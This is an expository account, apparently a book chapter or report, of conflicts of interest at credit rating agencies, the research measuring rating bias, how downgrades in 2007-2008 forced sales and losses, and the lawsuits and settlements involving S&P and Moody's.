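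Several former Moody's employees described how the pressure affected analysts. Richard Michalek, a lawyer in the group that rated CDOs, told the Senate that his group became less and less willing to refuse a deal. He said a bank's threat to take its business to a rival mattered even when the bank did not carry it out. When he questioned the terms of one deal, a banker answered "IBG-YBG", meaning "I'll be gone, you'll be gone".

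*Statement of Eric Kolchinsky* (Kolchinsky, 2010) describes emails in which senior managers at Moody's sent managing directors a list of every deal in the market and each agency's share. For most of 2007, Kolchinsky ran the business that rated subprime CDOs. The CDO group earned more than $200 million in the first half of that year, about a fifth of Moody's ratings revenue. In October, a few days after Moody's downgraded more than $33 billion of subprime bonds, an email reported that the group's market share had fallen from over 98% to 94%, and his manager immediately asked for an explanation of the deals it had missed.

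The previous month Kolchinsky had learned that Moody's was about to downgrade many of the 2006 subprime bonds severely. The CDOs his group was rating contained such bonds, and the group relied on the bonds' existing ratings. He believed that using ratings he knew to be wrong would be fraud. By his account, his manager declined to act, so he went to a more senior manager, and Moody's announced a procedure for lowering the bond ratings it used to rate CDOs. He lost his post in October and believes this was retaliation.

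*Testimony of Mark Froeba* (2010) traces the change in culture to 2000, when Moody's separated from its parent company and its senior managers could start receiving Moody's stock options. Froeba says analysts most feared getting a rating wrong when he joined in 1997, but by the time he left ten years later, they most feared reducing Moody's market share or upsetting a client. He says managers asked banks which analysts they found difficult, and later let banks keep particular analysts off their deals.

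These witnesses had reasons to be critical. Moody's had demoted and later suspended Kolchinsky and had eliminated Michalek's position, and Froeba had gone to work for a firm that advised on CDOs. Even so, Kolchinsky said that, to his knowledge, senior managers never explicitly forced anyone to lower credit standards, and Froeba said there was "never an explicit directive" to put market share above quality, but both described a workplace where analysts could see which decisions led to trouble.

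Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told the Senate that he was unaware of any misaligned incentives and knew of no employee who had lost a job over market share. He attributed revenue growth to the growth of debt markets. Kathleen Corbet, S&P's president from 2004 to 2007, said that nobody had ever come to her about pressure to build business. Both mainly blamed the housing market.

McDaniel argued that commercial success and quality go together because a rating business depends on accurate ratings. That is true in the long run, but Kolchinsky's managers were reviewing market share every few months. Moody's chief risk officer wrote in October 2007 that bankers' arguments, combined with the firm's focus on market share, created "a risk to ratings quality". McDaniel told the Senate that the passage was about the danger of absorbing the market's consensus, but it mentioned market share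 as well as that danger.

### Measuring the bias

Emails and testimony show that the pressure existed, but not how much it changed the ratings. Griffin and Tang measured one part of the effect by comparing an agency's ratings department with its surveillance department, which used the same model but had no business to win. The comparison covered 355 CDOs issued from 2002 to 2007 whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating.

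The surveillance analysts assumed more correlation between defaults in 58.6% of cases and less in 38.9%, and their correlation level was about 15% higher on average. They judged the debts in the pool to be at least one notch worse in 36.8% of CDOs and at least one notch better in 9.9%. As a result, they estimated that 1.6 percentage points more of the pool would default in the AAA scenario, on an average of 32.5%.

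A bank often had not finished buying a CDO's assets when the agency rated it, so the pool might have changed between the two reports. But Griffin and Tang found similar differences when the pool was complete or nearly complete. The differences also appeared before 2007, so the mortgage collapse cannot fully explain them. Under the surveillance department's estimates, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's test for that grade. The agency does not seem to have acted on these warnings.

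A CDO whose correlation figure rose by the average amount at surveillance had only about 9% higher odds of a deeper downgrade later. Changes in the estimated quality of the debts did not predict downgrades. The bias favored the banks, but it was small compared with the losses that followed. Comparing the two departments' figures also can't reveal any lenient assumptions they shared.

Coffee reports that He, Qian and Strahan tested whether important clients received better treatment, using mortgage securities sold from 2000 to 2006. By April 2009, tranches from the largest issuers had lost more value than tranches from small issuers, among both AAA securities and lower-rated ones. Investors apparently noticed a problem earlier, because from 2004 they demanded higher yields from large issuers than before. Large issuers may also have sold worse loans in ways the agencies missed, but that would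 not explain why investors noticed before the agencies did.

Commercial mortgages did not generally deteriorate as home loans did. Yet Coffee cites Stanton and Wallace, who found that agencies let issuers of commercial mortgage securities shrink the protective junior layers until they were too thin, which a sudden change in subprime lending cannot explain.

Becker and Milbourn compared corporate ratings when Fitch was a weak competitor with ratings when it was a strong one. Coffee reports, as do Benmelech and Dlugosz, that the study found more favourable and less informative ratings from the established agencies when competition was stronger, along with a higher share of investment-grade ratings. The data cover corporate bonds, where individual customers had the least power, so the effect on mortgage securities may have been larger. Evidence from other markets is less consistent, and Behr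 and colleagues describe research on competition and rating quality as mixed overall.

### Why shopping was not the main cause

Benmelech and Dlugosz tested directly for ratings shopping. If banks hid unfavourable ratings, securities with only one published rating should have done worse than others. They studied 30,499 tranches held by CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 and checked which the agencies had downgraded by January 2008.

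Tranches with one rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than tranches with three, after accounting for the type of security and when it was issued. Among tranches first rated AAA, those with one rating were about 14 points more likely to be downgraded than those with two. Tranches that only S&P had rated did worst in the full sample.

S&P attracted some banks because its model for CDOs of company debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. When S&P revised its criteria in December 2005, it put 35 tranches from 18 deals on watch for possible rating changes. S&P alone had rated 14 of the deals, and an analyst at the investment bank Nomura concluded that their issuers had probably shopped for ratings.

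But only about 6% of the tranches had a single rating, and more than 80% had two or three. Benmelech and Dlugosz therefore put more weight on errors in the agencies' models, which underestimated how many borrowers a national downturn would hurt at once. S&P and Fitch also gave the same initial rating to 81% of the tranches they both rated. If the agencies shared an error, a second rating gave investors little extra protection.

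This is strong evidence that banks did not usually find one lenient agency and hide the others' opinions, but weaker evidence that competition did no harm. A bank that wants two ratings can still threaten to drop the stricter agency, and both agencies may then relax their standards. Benmelech and Dlugosz acknowledge this, and it matches both the upward adjustments reported in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* and what Michalek said about threats that banks never carried out. A shared mistake would produce ratings that agree closely, but so would agencies matching one another's concessions.

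Commercial pressure can also help keep a modelling error from being corrected, since a stricter model may drive customers away. The firm could keep using an outdated correlation estimate without anyone having to fabricate one.

### The payer or the regulatory licence

Coffee divides the agencies' critics into two camps. His own camp blames the issuer-pays model. The other, which includes Partnoy, blames the regulatory licence and wants to take ratings out of the rules. White is closer to Partnoy. White's *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (2013) recommends less regulation and more competition among firms that provide information about credit, according to a summary by its publisher, the Mercatus Center.

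Coffee thinks more competition would probably make rating inflation worse as long as issuers choose which agency rates them. He also doubts that the licence explains the large agencies' dominance, because the newer NRSROs had the licence too but lacked a record that investors trusted.

The effects of issuers' fees and a stronger licence are hard to separate, because the large agencies had both from the mid-1970s. Economists have looked for cases where only one changed.

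| Event | Who paid the agency | Change in its official role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P starts charging issuers, 1974 | Investors, then issuers | None yet | S&P's ratings rise to Moody's level |
| SEC adopts its rule, 1975 | Issuers already paid Moody's | Stronger | Moody's ratings become more generous |
| SEC recognises Egan-Jones | Investors throughout | New | Quality does not fall |

Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared S&P's ratings with Moody's before and after S&P began charging issuers, which Moody's already did. Behr and colleagues report that the study found S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's after the change. This suggests that who pays affects the ratings, but higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before.

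Behr and colleagues studied the second case themselves by comparing bonds that Moody's had rated by the end of May 1975 with bonds it rated between July 1975 and the end of 1978, counting defaults up to the end of 1987. About 2.2% of the older group defaulted, and the newer group's default rate was 4.3 percentage points higher, even though its bonds had less time to default. The difference shrank somewhat but remained when they compared bonds with the same rating. In the published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, companies first rated Baa after the rule were also 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade.

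Repeating the analysis with other years as the rule's start date produced no similar results. Moody's still ranked companies in the right order, so its ratings had become more generous but not useless.

Behr and colleagues describe the rule as largely unexpected and found no news reports discussing it beforehand, but in November 1973 the SEC had already published a draft that relied on ratings. If Moody's relaxed its standards early, the comparison understates the effect. A more serious problem is that the older group consisted of bonds already on the market, while the newer group consisted of new issues. Companies that borrowed in the late 1970s may have been riskier in ways that the ratings did not capture, regardless of the SEC's rule.

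In the third case, the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones gained NRSRO status. Behr and colleagues cite Bruno and co-authors, who found that the quality of its ratings did not decline, and two studies in which investor-paid ratings were more accurate than issuer-paid ones. This supports Coffee, since an agency that investors paid was not corrupted by gaining an official licence. But Egan-Jones was a small firm that had built its business on independence from issuers, and the large agencies might have behaved differently.

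The upward pressure on ratings probably came more from who paid for them than from the agencies' licence. The licence made that pressure harder to resist, because issuers had to buy ratings and many investors had to use them even after the ratings became less reliable. Changing who pays would not remove every conflict of interest. Some buyers also want generous ratings, as McGuire told the SEC, and Coffee adds that investors dislike downgrades of securities they already hold.

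Neither cause explains why the failure was so concentrated in structured finance. Issuers also paid for corporate bond ratings, and official rules relied on them, yet Coffee notes that those ratings did not suffer similar problems. The banks that arranged mortgage securities were larger and more regular customers than any company selling bonds. They could also redesign a security until it got the rating they wanted, and few buyers could check the result.

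## How downgrades in 2007 and 2008 forced sales and losses

The agencies began to lower their ratings of mortgage securities in the summer of 2007. Over a few days in July, Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of securities backed by subprime loans. In October, Moody's began downgrading the CDOs that held such securities. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings about more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

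In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by asset-backed securities, and 14% of those it had first rated AAA. Coval and colleagues also report that 27 of the 30 AAA tranches in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 were downgraded to junk. More than 11,000 downgrades in this wave affected AAA-rated securities.

Rating agencies usually downgrade companies one at a time, after bad news about each company's business, but they downgraded mortgage securities in waves because thousands of ratings rested on the same forecast of house prices. The Committee on the Global Financial System's *Ratings in structured finance* (2008), a report by central bank officials, traces how that forecast changed. In January 2007 the agencies expected no overall fall in US house prices during the downturn. By July they expected a fall of about 10%, and by January 2008,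 20%. Each revision raised the expected losses on every pool of home loans at once.

### From one downgrade to the next

A rating trigger is a clause or rule that requires a sale, more collateral or more capital when a rating falls. Suppose a pension fund owns bonds with a face value of $100 million, and its mandate allows only investment-grade debt. The bonds trade at 96 cents on the dollar. An agency then lowers them from BBB- to BB+, which is below investment grade, and well-informed investors decide they are worth 92 cents. But many other owners have similar mandates, so most of the usual buyers are also trying to sell, and the fund can get only 82 cents. It loses $14 million, $4 million because of the bad news and $10 million because it had to sell quickly.

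The low price also hurts owners who don't have to sell. Suppose a bank holds another $200 million in face value of the bonds and has to value them at the latest market price. It has $1 billion of assets and $60 million of capital, and its lenders require capital of at least 5% of assets.

| | Bonds fall to 92 cents | Bonds fall to 82 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's loss | $8 million | $28 million |
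| Capital left | $52 million | $32 million |
| Capital as a share of assets | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| Assets it must sell to return to 5% | None | $332 million |

The bank can keep everything it owns at 92 cents, but at 82 cents it has to sell $332 million of assets, more than three times what the pension fund sold. It will probably sell whatever still has buyers, which can lower the prices of those assets and weaken others who own them. The bank is also now a riskier borrower, so an agency may downgrade the bank's own debt and set off the triggers in its contracts.

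Some investment managers told central bank interviewers that their mandates let them delay sales after a downgrade, to avoid everyone selling into a falling market at once. But a manager who expects others to sell has a reason to sell first, even if the mandate allows waiting.

Ratings also affected the supply of home loans. The agencies made their criteria for subprime securities much stricter in July 2007, just after regulators had issued new guidance and while investors were becoming less willing to invest in the loans. Many lenders stopped making subprime loans. Borrowers who had planned to refinance before their interest rates rose could no longer do so, which made further defaults and downgrades more likely.

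Some companies built the agencies' requirements into the way they operated, which the Committee on the Global Financial System calls "hard-wiring". Its main example is the structured investment vehicle (SIV), a company that borrowed for short periods to buy longer-term, highly rated assets and earned the difference in interest. On average, only about 7% of a SIV's funding came from the notes that absorbed losses first, so a 3.5% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out half the value of those notes.

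A SIV could get top ratings on its own debt only if it passed tests of capital and liquidity. If falling prices made it fail the tests, it had to stop growing or sell assets to repay its senior lenders. This protected lenders when a single SIV was in trouble, but in 2007 many were in trouble at once, and each round of sales lowered prices and made more of them fail the tests. Lenders were also refusing to renew their loans, so the tests explain only part of the selling. Total SIV assets shrank from $400 billion in June to $200 billion by mid-December.

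### AIG, the bond insurers and the money market funds

AIG had sold credit default swaps on the safest tranches of CDOs. The buyers relied on AIG's high rating, and the contracts let them demand collateral if the CDOs lost value or an agency downgraded AIG. Buyers began demanding collateral in the summer of 2007. By October 2008, AIG had written off $33.2 billion on CDOs of this kind, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz.

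On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three large agencies downgraded AIG. The buyers of its credit default swaps could now demand billions of dollars more in collateral, and AIG did not have the cash. AIG was also losing cash through securities lending. It had lent out its insurance subsidiaries' securities in exchange for cash and invested much of that cash in mortgage securities, and the borrowers now wanted their cash back. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

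Bond insurers such as Ambac and MBIA had mainly guaranteed the debts of American cities and states. An insured bond was rated at least as highly as its insurer, so a city could get a AAA rating for its bonds by buying insurance. Without AAA ratings of their own, the insurers had little to sell. The large insurers had capital equal to less than 1% of the debt they guaranteed. From the 1990s they also guaranteed tranches of structured securities. In the last quarter of 2007, losses on these guarantees helped to cut Ambac's shareholders' equity by nearly 60% and MBIA's by about 44%. Both companies had lost their AAA ratings by the end of June 2008.

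When an insurer was downgraded, the bonds it had guaranteed could be downgraded too, even if the finances of the cities that issued them had not changed. The insurers declined more slowly than AIG because they had to cover missed payments as these came due, and generally did not have to hand over collateral whenever prices dropped.

Money market funds suffered because a rating stayed high for too long. Lehman's short-term debt still had top-tier ratings when the bank failed, so it had counted as eligible under the SEC's rules for these funds. The Reserve Primary Fund, which had more than $60 billion of assets, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. This was only a little over 1% of its assets, but a fund could report its usual share price of $1 only if its assets were worth at least 99.5 cents a share. On 16 September the Reserve Primary Fund announced a price of 97 cents. Investors rushed to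 withdraw from similar funds, and three days later the Treasury announced a temporary guarantee for money market funds.

### Measuring forced sales

*Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, 2009) separated the effect of forced selling from that of the bad news in a downgrade by tracking bond prices afterwards. The price should stay down if investors were only reacting to the news, but recover as other buyers gradually arrive if owners were forced to sell.

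One study used records of insurers' holdings and trades to examine 1,179 US corporate bonds that fell from investment grade to speculative grade between 2001 and 2005. Insurers owned about a third of investment-grade corporate bonds but only 8% of speculative ones. Because they all faced similar rules, they tended to sell at the same time and could not easily buy from one another.

After adjusting for general market movements, Ellul and colleagues found that the median bond lost more than 11% in the three weeks after its downgrade and regained most of that by the sixteenth week. An insurer that sold $100 million of such bonds at the low point therefore lost roughly $11 million, most of which it could have recovered by waiting.

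Bond prices fell further when the owners were under more pressure. Bonds held mainly by insurers with little spare capital lost over 14% in five weeks, compared with less than 8% for bonds held by better-capitalised insurers. The insurers short of capital were also more likely to sell straight away. Bonds that agencies had downgraded only as far as BBB-, which insurers could still hold on easier terms, showed no comparable rebound. Bond prices also showed no such rebound after very large sales unrelated to ratings.

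This is good evidence that the rules pushed prices below what the bonds were worth. Ellul and colleagues cite a study by Ambrose, Cai and Helwege, which found that insurers sold only a small part of their holdings around a downgrade. They reply that even a small forced sale can move the price a long way when buyers are hard to find. However, they had to infer each bond's true value from its later price, so some of the rebounds may have had other causes.

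Their evidence comes from company bonds in fairly calm years. In the final version of the paper, Ellul and colleagues report larger price effects when insurers were in distress and other potential buyers were short of capital, which suggests that forced sales would do more damage in a crisis. But insurers did not always sell a security when it was downgraded. In a later paper, Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad compare insurers in states with different accounting rules. Insurers that had less need to report market values were less likely to sell downgraded asset-backed securities during the crisis. They instead raised capital by selling bonds that had gone up in value, which spread the selling to markets unrelated to mortgages.

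Many CDO owners could not have sold at a reasonable price. Beltran, Cordell and Thomas (2013), in *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs*, describe a market where trading had practically stopped and the few remaining prices seemed well below what the securities were worth. One explanation is that owners knew more about their CDOs than buyers did, so buyers assumed anything on offer was bad. Owners that had to value their CDOs at those prices reported large losses without selling anything.

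### How wrong the ratings were

A rating is supposed to forecast whether investors will be repaid, so prices in a panic are a poor test of it. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) instead measured actual losses, using payment records through the end of 2013 for nearly all RMBS issued up to 2008 without government backing.

| Rating at issue | Amount issued | Losses by end of 2013 | Share lost |
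|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | $4,402 billion | $95 billion | 2.2% |
| AA | $264 billion | $87 billion | 33.1% |
| A | $145 billion | $56 billion | 38.8% |
| BBB | $102 billion | $48 billion | 46.9% |
| Below investment grade | $53 billion | $28 billion | 52.6% |

Ospina and Uhlig put the average loss on AAA securities at 2.3%. Those backed by subprime loans lost 0.42%, and those backed by Alt-A loans lost 6.5%. An investor who bought AAA securities at issue and held them would have earned about 2.4% to 3.3% a year, depending on what the remaining debts were worth in 2013. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 3% to 4% in 2008. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that AAA securities "did ok" and that the errors in their ratings were modest.

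The AAA securities did much better than the usual story of the crisis suggests, but much worse than AAA debt should. Moody's published benchmark for a AAA security was an expected loss of 0.0055% over ten years, or $5,500 on $100 million. The average loss was 2.3%, or $2.3 million, about 400 times as much. The subprime securities lost less, but still about 76 times the benchmark. Ospina and Uhlig accept that losses of this size would be normal for a BBB security but are far too high for a AAA one.

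The benchmark is an average over good and bad decades, so one bad decade cannot prove it wrong, but such decades must be very rare for it to hold. Suppose AAA mortgage securities lose 2.3% in a housing crash and nothing otherwise. Their expected loss then matches the benchmark only if a crash comes in about one decade out of 400. The United States had already had a nationwide fall in house prices in the 1930s. Although the later fall was steeper, it is hard to see how anyone could have been confident that crashes were that rare.

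Losses also varied widely around the average. About three-quarters of AAA securities had little or no loss, but some lost almost everything. AAA securities issued from 2006 to 2008 lost 4.8% on average, and BBB securities from the same years lost about 71%.

The number of downgrades is a poor guide to how much money investors lost, because many securities with small losses still ended up with very low ratings. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) states that over 90% of the AAA ratings given to mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007 later fell to junk. This is compatible with modest losses, because S&P's ratings concern whether investors will be paid in full and on time. A bond that is almost certain to lose 1% of its value therefore deserves a very low rating, even though its owner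 will recover nearly everything.

CDOs did far worse. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) identified 727 publicly traded CDOs built mainly from mortgage and other asset-backed securities, worth $641 billion when issued between 1999 and 2007. It estimated that $420 billion of this, or 65%, would have to be written off, and most of it already had been.

This is consistent with the small losses on AAA RMBS because many of the CDOs held the thin middle tranches of mortgage securities. Cordell and colleagues found that, on average, losses on a subprime pool had to reach about 23% before they touched its AAA tranches, but losses of only 8% wiped out its BBB tranches. If every pool loses 12%, investors in the AAA tranches get all their money back, but a CDO that holds only BBB tranches is worthless, and so is its own AAA tranche. In early 2007, most forecasts put losses on subprime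 pools at 3% to 5%, about a third of the loss in this example.

The $420 billion is also larger than the total loss on all the mortgage securities in Ospina and Uhlig's study, about $314 billion by the end of 2013. One reason is that synthetic CDOs let banks use the same bond many times. Cordell and colleagues calculate that $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets. When such a bond failed, a synthetic CDO's investors lost money to whoever had taken the other side of its contract. Some losses were also counted more than once, because 628 of the 727 CDOs held at least a few tranches of other CDOs. The economy therefore lost less than $420 billion overall, but the losses fell heavily on a small number of firms.

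By October 2008, Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion on such CDOs and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion, in addition to AIG's $33.2 billion. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the greatest losses fell on the banks that had arranged CDOs and the companies that had guaranteed them. They had kept the tranches they considered safest, relying on their own models rather than the agencies to judge those tranches. But the Committee on the Global Financial System thinks they relied on the agencies' ratings of the mortgage securities inside the CDOs.

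### Whether the downgrades caused the crisis

The Senate investigators called the downgrades of July 2007 the "most immediate cause" of the financial crisis. In their account, the downgrades revealed that supposedly safe securities were risky, and the market for them collapsed. The timing gives this some support, since lending against mortgage assets began to freeze the following month.

But the same investigators say the agencies acted because of "skyrocketing mortgage delinquencies and securities plummeting in value". By then house prices were falling and New Century was bankrupt, so the agencies were late in reporting a problem that many investors could already see.

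Ospina and Uhlig's results also point to house prices as a cause of the losses. They compared securities whose loans came from different states, and found that each additional 1% fall in house prices between 2006 and 2009 added losses of about 0.5% of the amount issued. But generous ratings may have contributed to the fall in prices. The Committee on the Global Financial System suggests that errors in the agencies' models may have fed a nationwide lending boom, which tied together local housing markets that had previously moved separately.

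Other economists emphasise a run, in which lenders withdraw their money because they fear that others will do so first. The best evidence for this is that the SIVs lost their funding although only a very small part of their holdings had been downgraded. Lenders could not tell which SIVs owned subprime securities, so they withdrew from all of them. Market prices during the crisis also seem too low for defaults alone to explain. Ospina and Uhlig cite research by Stanton and Wallace showing that no reasonable forecast of mortgage defaults could justify the prices of an index tied to AAA subprime securities.

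A run of this kind still depended partly on ratings. The Committee reports one account that many lenders to SIVs and similar companies had looked only at the rating and had never asked what the companies owned. When these lenders stopped trusting ratings, they had no other information to use. Some investors, such as experienced mutual fund managers, were more careful.

Ospina and Uhlig find it puzzling that mortgage losses of less than $350 billion, under 2.5% of US annual output, could bring down the world's financial system. Borrowing explains much of this. An investor who owns a security outright can absorb the average loss of 2.3% fairly easily. But the AAA rating let a bank hold $100 million of mortgage tranches with only $1.6 million of capital, so the same percentage loss would exceed that capital by $700,000.

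The original ratings were therefore probably a more important cause of the crisis than the downgrades. They helped place the securities with owners who could not afford even small losses, and those owners would have been in trouble once the loans failed, whatever the agencies did in July 2007. The downgrades made matters worse because everyone learned of them at the same time and because they set off triggers. AIG's downgrade in September 2008 is the clearest example of one that forced immediate payments, but AIG had already been handing over collateral for more than a year as the prices of its CDOs fell.

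## Whether the agencies could be held liable for an opinion

Investors who lost money on mortgage securities sued the banks that arranged them and the agencies that rated them, and the banks paid far more. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) cites estimates that financial institutions have paid $250 billion since 2009 in litigation over these securities. S&P and Moody's together paid federal and state governments about $2.2 billion, less than 1% of that sum.

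Before the crisis, the agencies had two protections against liability. Some courts treated their ratings as a kind of journalism, and an SEC rule exempted the agencies from a liability that other experts bear when a company sells securities to the public.

### Ratings as protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits when courts can penalise speech. In 1964 the Supreme Court ruled that a public official who sues a newspaper for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the newspaper knew its statement was false or recklessly, not just carelessly, ignored whether it was true. The agencies persuaded some courts that ratings resemble other financial publications and deserve the same protection (Bradshaw, 2021, *Credit Rating Agencies*).

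A Colorado school district sold bonds without hiring Moody's. The district sued after Moody's published a comment that the outlook for its debt was negative. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protected the comment because it was too vague for anyone to prove false.

Moody's was acting much like a newspaper in that case, since it gave the public an unrequested opinion of a borrower. The comparison is weaker for a mortgage security, where the arranging bank chose the agency, paid it, and designed the tranches around the agency's criteria. Congress rejected the comparison in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis, which calls the agencies' work "fundamentally commercial in character".

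### The exemption for recognised agencies

A company that sells securities to the public must first file a registration statement with the SEC, describing the company and the securities. If the statement relies on an expert such as an accountant, engineer or appraiser, the expert must consent in writing to be named. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can then sue the expert if its part of the statement is misleading, and the burden is on the expert to prove that it took proper care.

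From 1982, Rule 436(g) exempted rating agencies that the SEC recognised as NRSROs from this liability. An issuer could print an NRSRO's rating in its registration statement without the agency's consent. The exemption did not cover other rating agencies, as the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011) points out. SEC recognition thus gave an agency's ratings legal force and reduced its liability for them.

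An investor's mandate could require her to act on a rating as though it were a fact, but if she sued over it, the agency could argue that it had only published an opinion. An accountant who carelessly approved false accounts in a registration statement that included the rating could not use that defense.

### What the courts decided after the crisis

The free-speech defence depends on the speech being of public concern. In 1985 the Supreme Court considered a credit report in which Dun & Bradstreet, then the owner of Moody's, falsely said that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The Court gave the report less protection because it had gone privately to five subscribers.

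Judges applied the same reasoning to structured securities. In September 2009 a federal court in New York let investors led by Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank proceed with a suit over a structured investment vehicle (SIV). The court ruled that the First Amendment did not protect the ratings, because the agencies had given them to a select group of investors and not to the public. Zhou and Kumar (2012) report in *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against the Credit Rating Agencies* that several courts reached the same conclusion over the next two and a half years. This mattered because banks usually sold the most complex structured products privately.

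Even when an agency lost the free-speech defence, investors still had to show at least that it knowingly issued a misleading rating, that they reasonably relied on the rating, and that the rating contributed to their losses, according to Zhou and Kumar. The court in the Abu Dhabi case also treated a rating as an opinion. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that investors can challenge such an opinion only if the agency did not "genuinely believe" it.

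Under that test, investors who lost money on a rating have no claim if the analyst sincerely used a bad estimate of default correlation, because she believed her rating. They do have a claim if she knew the estimate was wrong and kept it to please a bank, but they need internal emails or a witness to prove it. Both failures had the same effect on investors, and much of the damage came from sincere errors.

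Investors in public bonds also lost. In October 2013 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims over S&P's ratings of certain corporate bonds because the investors had not set out their case in enough detail, according to *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Claims Against the McGraw-Hill Companies* (2013) by Cahill, the law firm that represented S&P's parent company.

Other investors, who held mortgage securities, tried to get around Rule 436(g) by arguing that the agencies had effectively been underwriters, since they helped decide how large each tranche could be. Section 11 also covers underwriters, the firms that buy securities from an issuer to resell them. The federal appeals court in New York rejected the argument in 2011. It read the law as covering only those who take part in distributing securities to investors, and helping to design a security was not enough.

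An Australian court took a different view in a case brought by Bathurst Regional Council and other local councils in New South Wales. They had bought notes that the Dutch bank ABN Amro created in 2006 as a heavily leveraged bet on the credit of large companies. S&P rated the notes AAA, but the councils lost more than 90% of their money. In November 2012 Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court ruled that S&P had been negligent and that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes that rating.

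Jagot found that S&P owed a duty of care to potential buyers of the notes, although it had no contract with them. ABN Amro had paid for the rating to show to investors, and S&P knew they would rely on it. The councils could not have analysed the notes themselves. Jagot also rejected S&P's argument that its disclaimers protected it. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2014.

The Australian councils had to show only that a competent agency would have done better, not that S&P disbelieved its own rating. An agency can therefore be liable for a sincere error. But the facts were unusually favourable to the councils, because S&P had rated a new type of security for a known purpose and a small set of likely buyers. Investors would find it harder to win a case over a company bond rating that anyone can read online.

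### The governments' lawsuits

In February 2013 the US Justice Department sued S&P for $5 billion under a 1989 law that penalises fraud affecting federally insured financial institutions. The department mainly alleged that S&P had falsely promised that its ratings were objective and independent of its business interests. A claim about how a firm works is much easier to prove false than a forecast of defaults.

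S&P replied that these promises were "puffery", sales talk too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, and that the banks could not have been fooled because they had the same information and models as its analysts. In July 2013 Judge David Carter refused to dismiss the case. Carrier Management (2013) quotes him asking whether S&P meant that its ratings "added absolutely zero material value as a predictor of creditworthiness". The ABA Journal's *Federal judge OKs feds' $5B suit against Standard & Poor's* reports that he called the puffery defence "deeply and unavoidably troubling".

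S&P's argument that sophisticated buyers placed no weight on its objectivity is poor evidence of what its customers believed, because a defendant will use any argument that might end a case. If the argument was right, though, those buyers must have wanted ratings for some other reason, such as the regulatory licence, which would count against the view that ratings sell because investors trust them.

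The case never reached trial. S&P settled in February 2015, and Moody's settled in January 2017 before the Justice Department had sued it.

| | S&P, 2015 | Moody's, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civil penalty | $687.5 million | $437.5 million |
| Paid to states and the District of Columbia | $687.5 million (19 states) | $426.3 million (21 states) |
| Total | $1,375 million | $863.8 million |
| Finding that the company broke the law | None | None |

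S&P also paid $125 million to CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, over its ratings of three SIVs, according to S&P's parent company, McGraw Hill Financial (2015).

Both companies signed statements of fact, and S&P's covers its mortgage ratings from 2004 to 2007. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*, S&P acknowledged that the likely effect on its relationships with issuers had influenced when it tested and introduced updates to its CDO model. It also acknowledged that relevant staff knew in 2007 that many loans behind the securities they were rating were delinquent and that losses were probable. S&P still kept issuing and confirming high ratings without allowing for the downgrades it expected. It withdrew its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of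 the United States.

Moody's acknowledged that it had departed from its published standards. From 2004 it rated some CDO tranches Aaa, its highest grade, under a more lenient test than its published one. It extended the practice to all Aaa CDO securities in 2005 and authorised it for all Aaa structured securities in 2006. Many of the banks arranging deals knew about this, but Moody's did not tell the market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody's* also describes a tool that Moody's used for mortgage securities from 2001. For tranches below Aaa, the tool was built to reproduce an earlier model's ratings and did not calculate expected losses. In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that an initial check showed "our ratings are 4 notches off".

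These admissions of fact are significant, but neither company admitted that its conduct was illegal. Moody's (2017) told shareholders that it stood behind the integrity of its ratings and had not admitted liability. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with S&P released the company from federal civil claims, including fraud and negligence, over its structured ratings from 2004 to 2007. No US court therefore decided whether the conduct was fraud.

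The payments were large but affordable. White gives 2012 operating profits of $850 million for S&P's ratings business and $1.1 billion for Moody's Corporation. At those rates, S&P's government settlement cost about nineteen months' profit and Moody's about nine. Moody's also agreed to keep its analysts out of commercial discussions and to have its chief executive certify compliance for at least five years, although some of the measures it promised were already in place.

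### The repeal that lasted a day in practice

The SEC asked for comments on ending the Rule 436(g) exemption in October 2009. Of the eleven letters it published in response, five came from employees and consultants of the four largest agencies. All five opposed the change, and some suggested that the agencies might refuse to be named or might leave certain markets. Three of the four letters in favour came from CalPERS and two associations of large investors. Congress then repealed the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, signed on 21 July 2010, with effect from the next day.

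The large agencies announced around that date that they would not consent to having their ratings printed in prospectuses. SEC rules required the prospectus for an asset-backed security to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, so without the agency's consent, an issuer could not lawfully print the rating or leave it out. Ordinary company bonds were largely unaffected because the rules did not require their issuers to disclose ratings.

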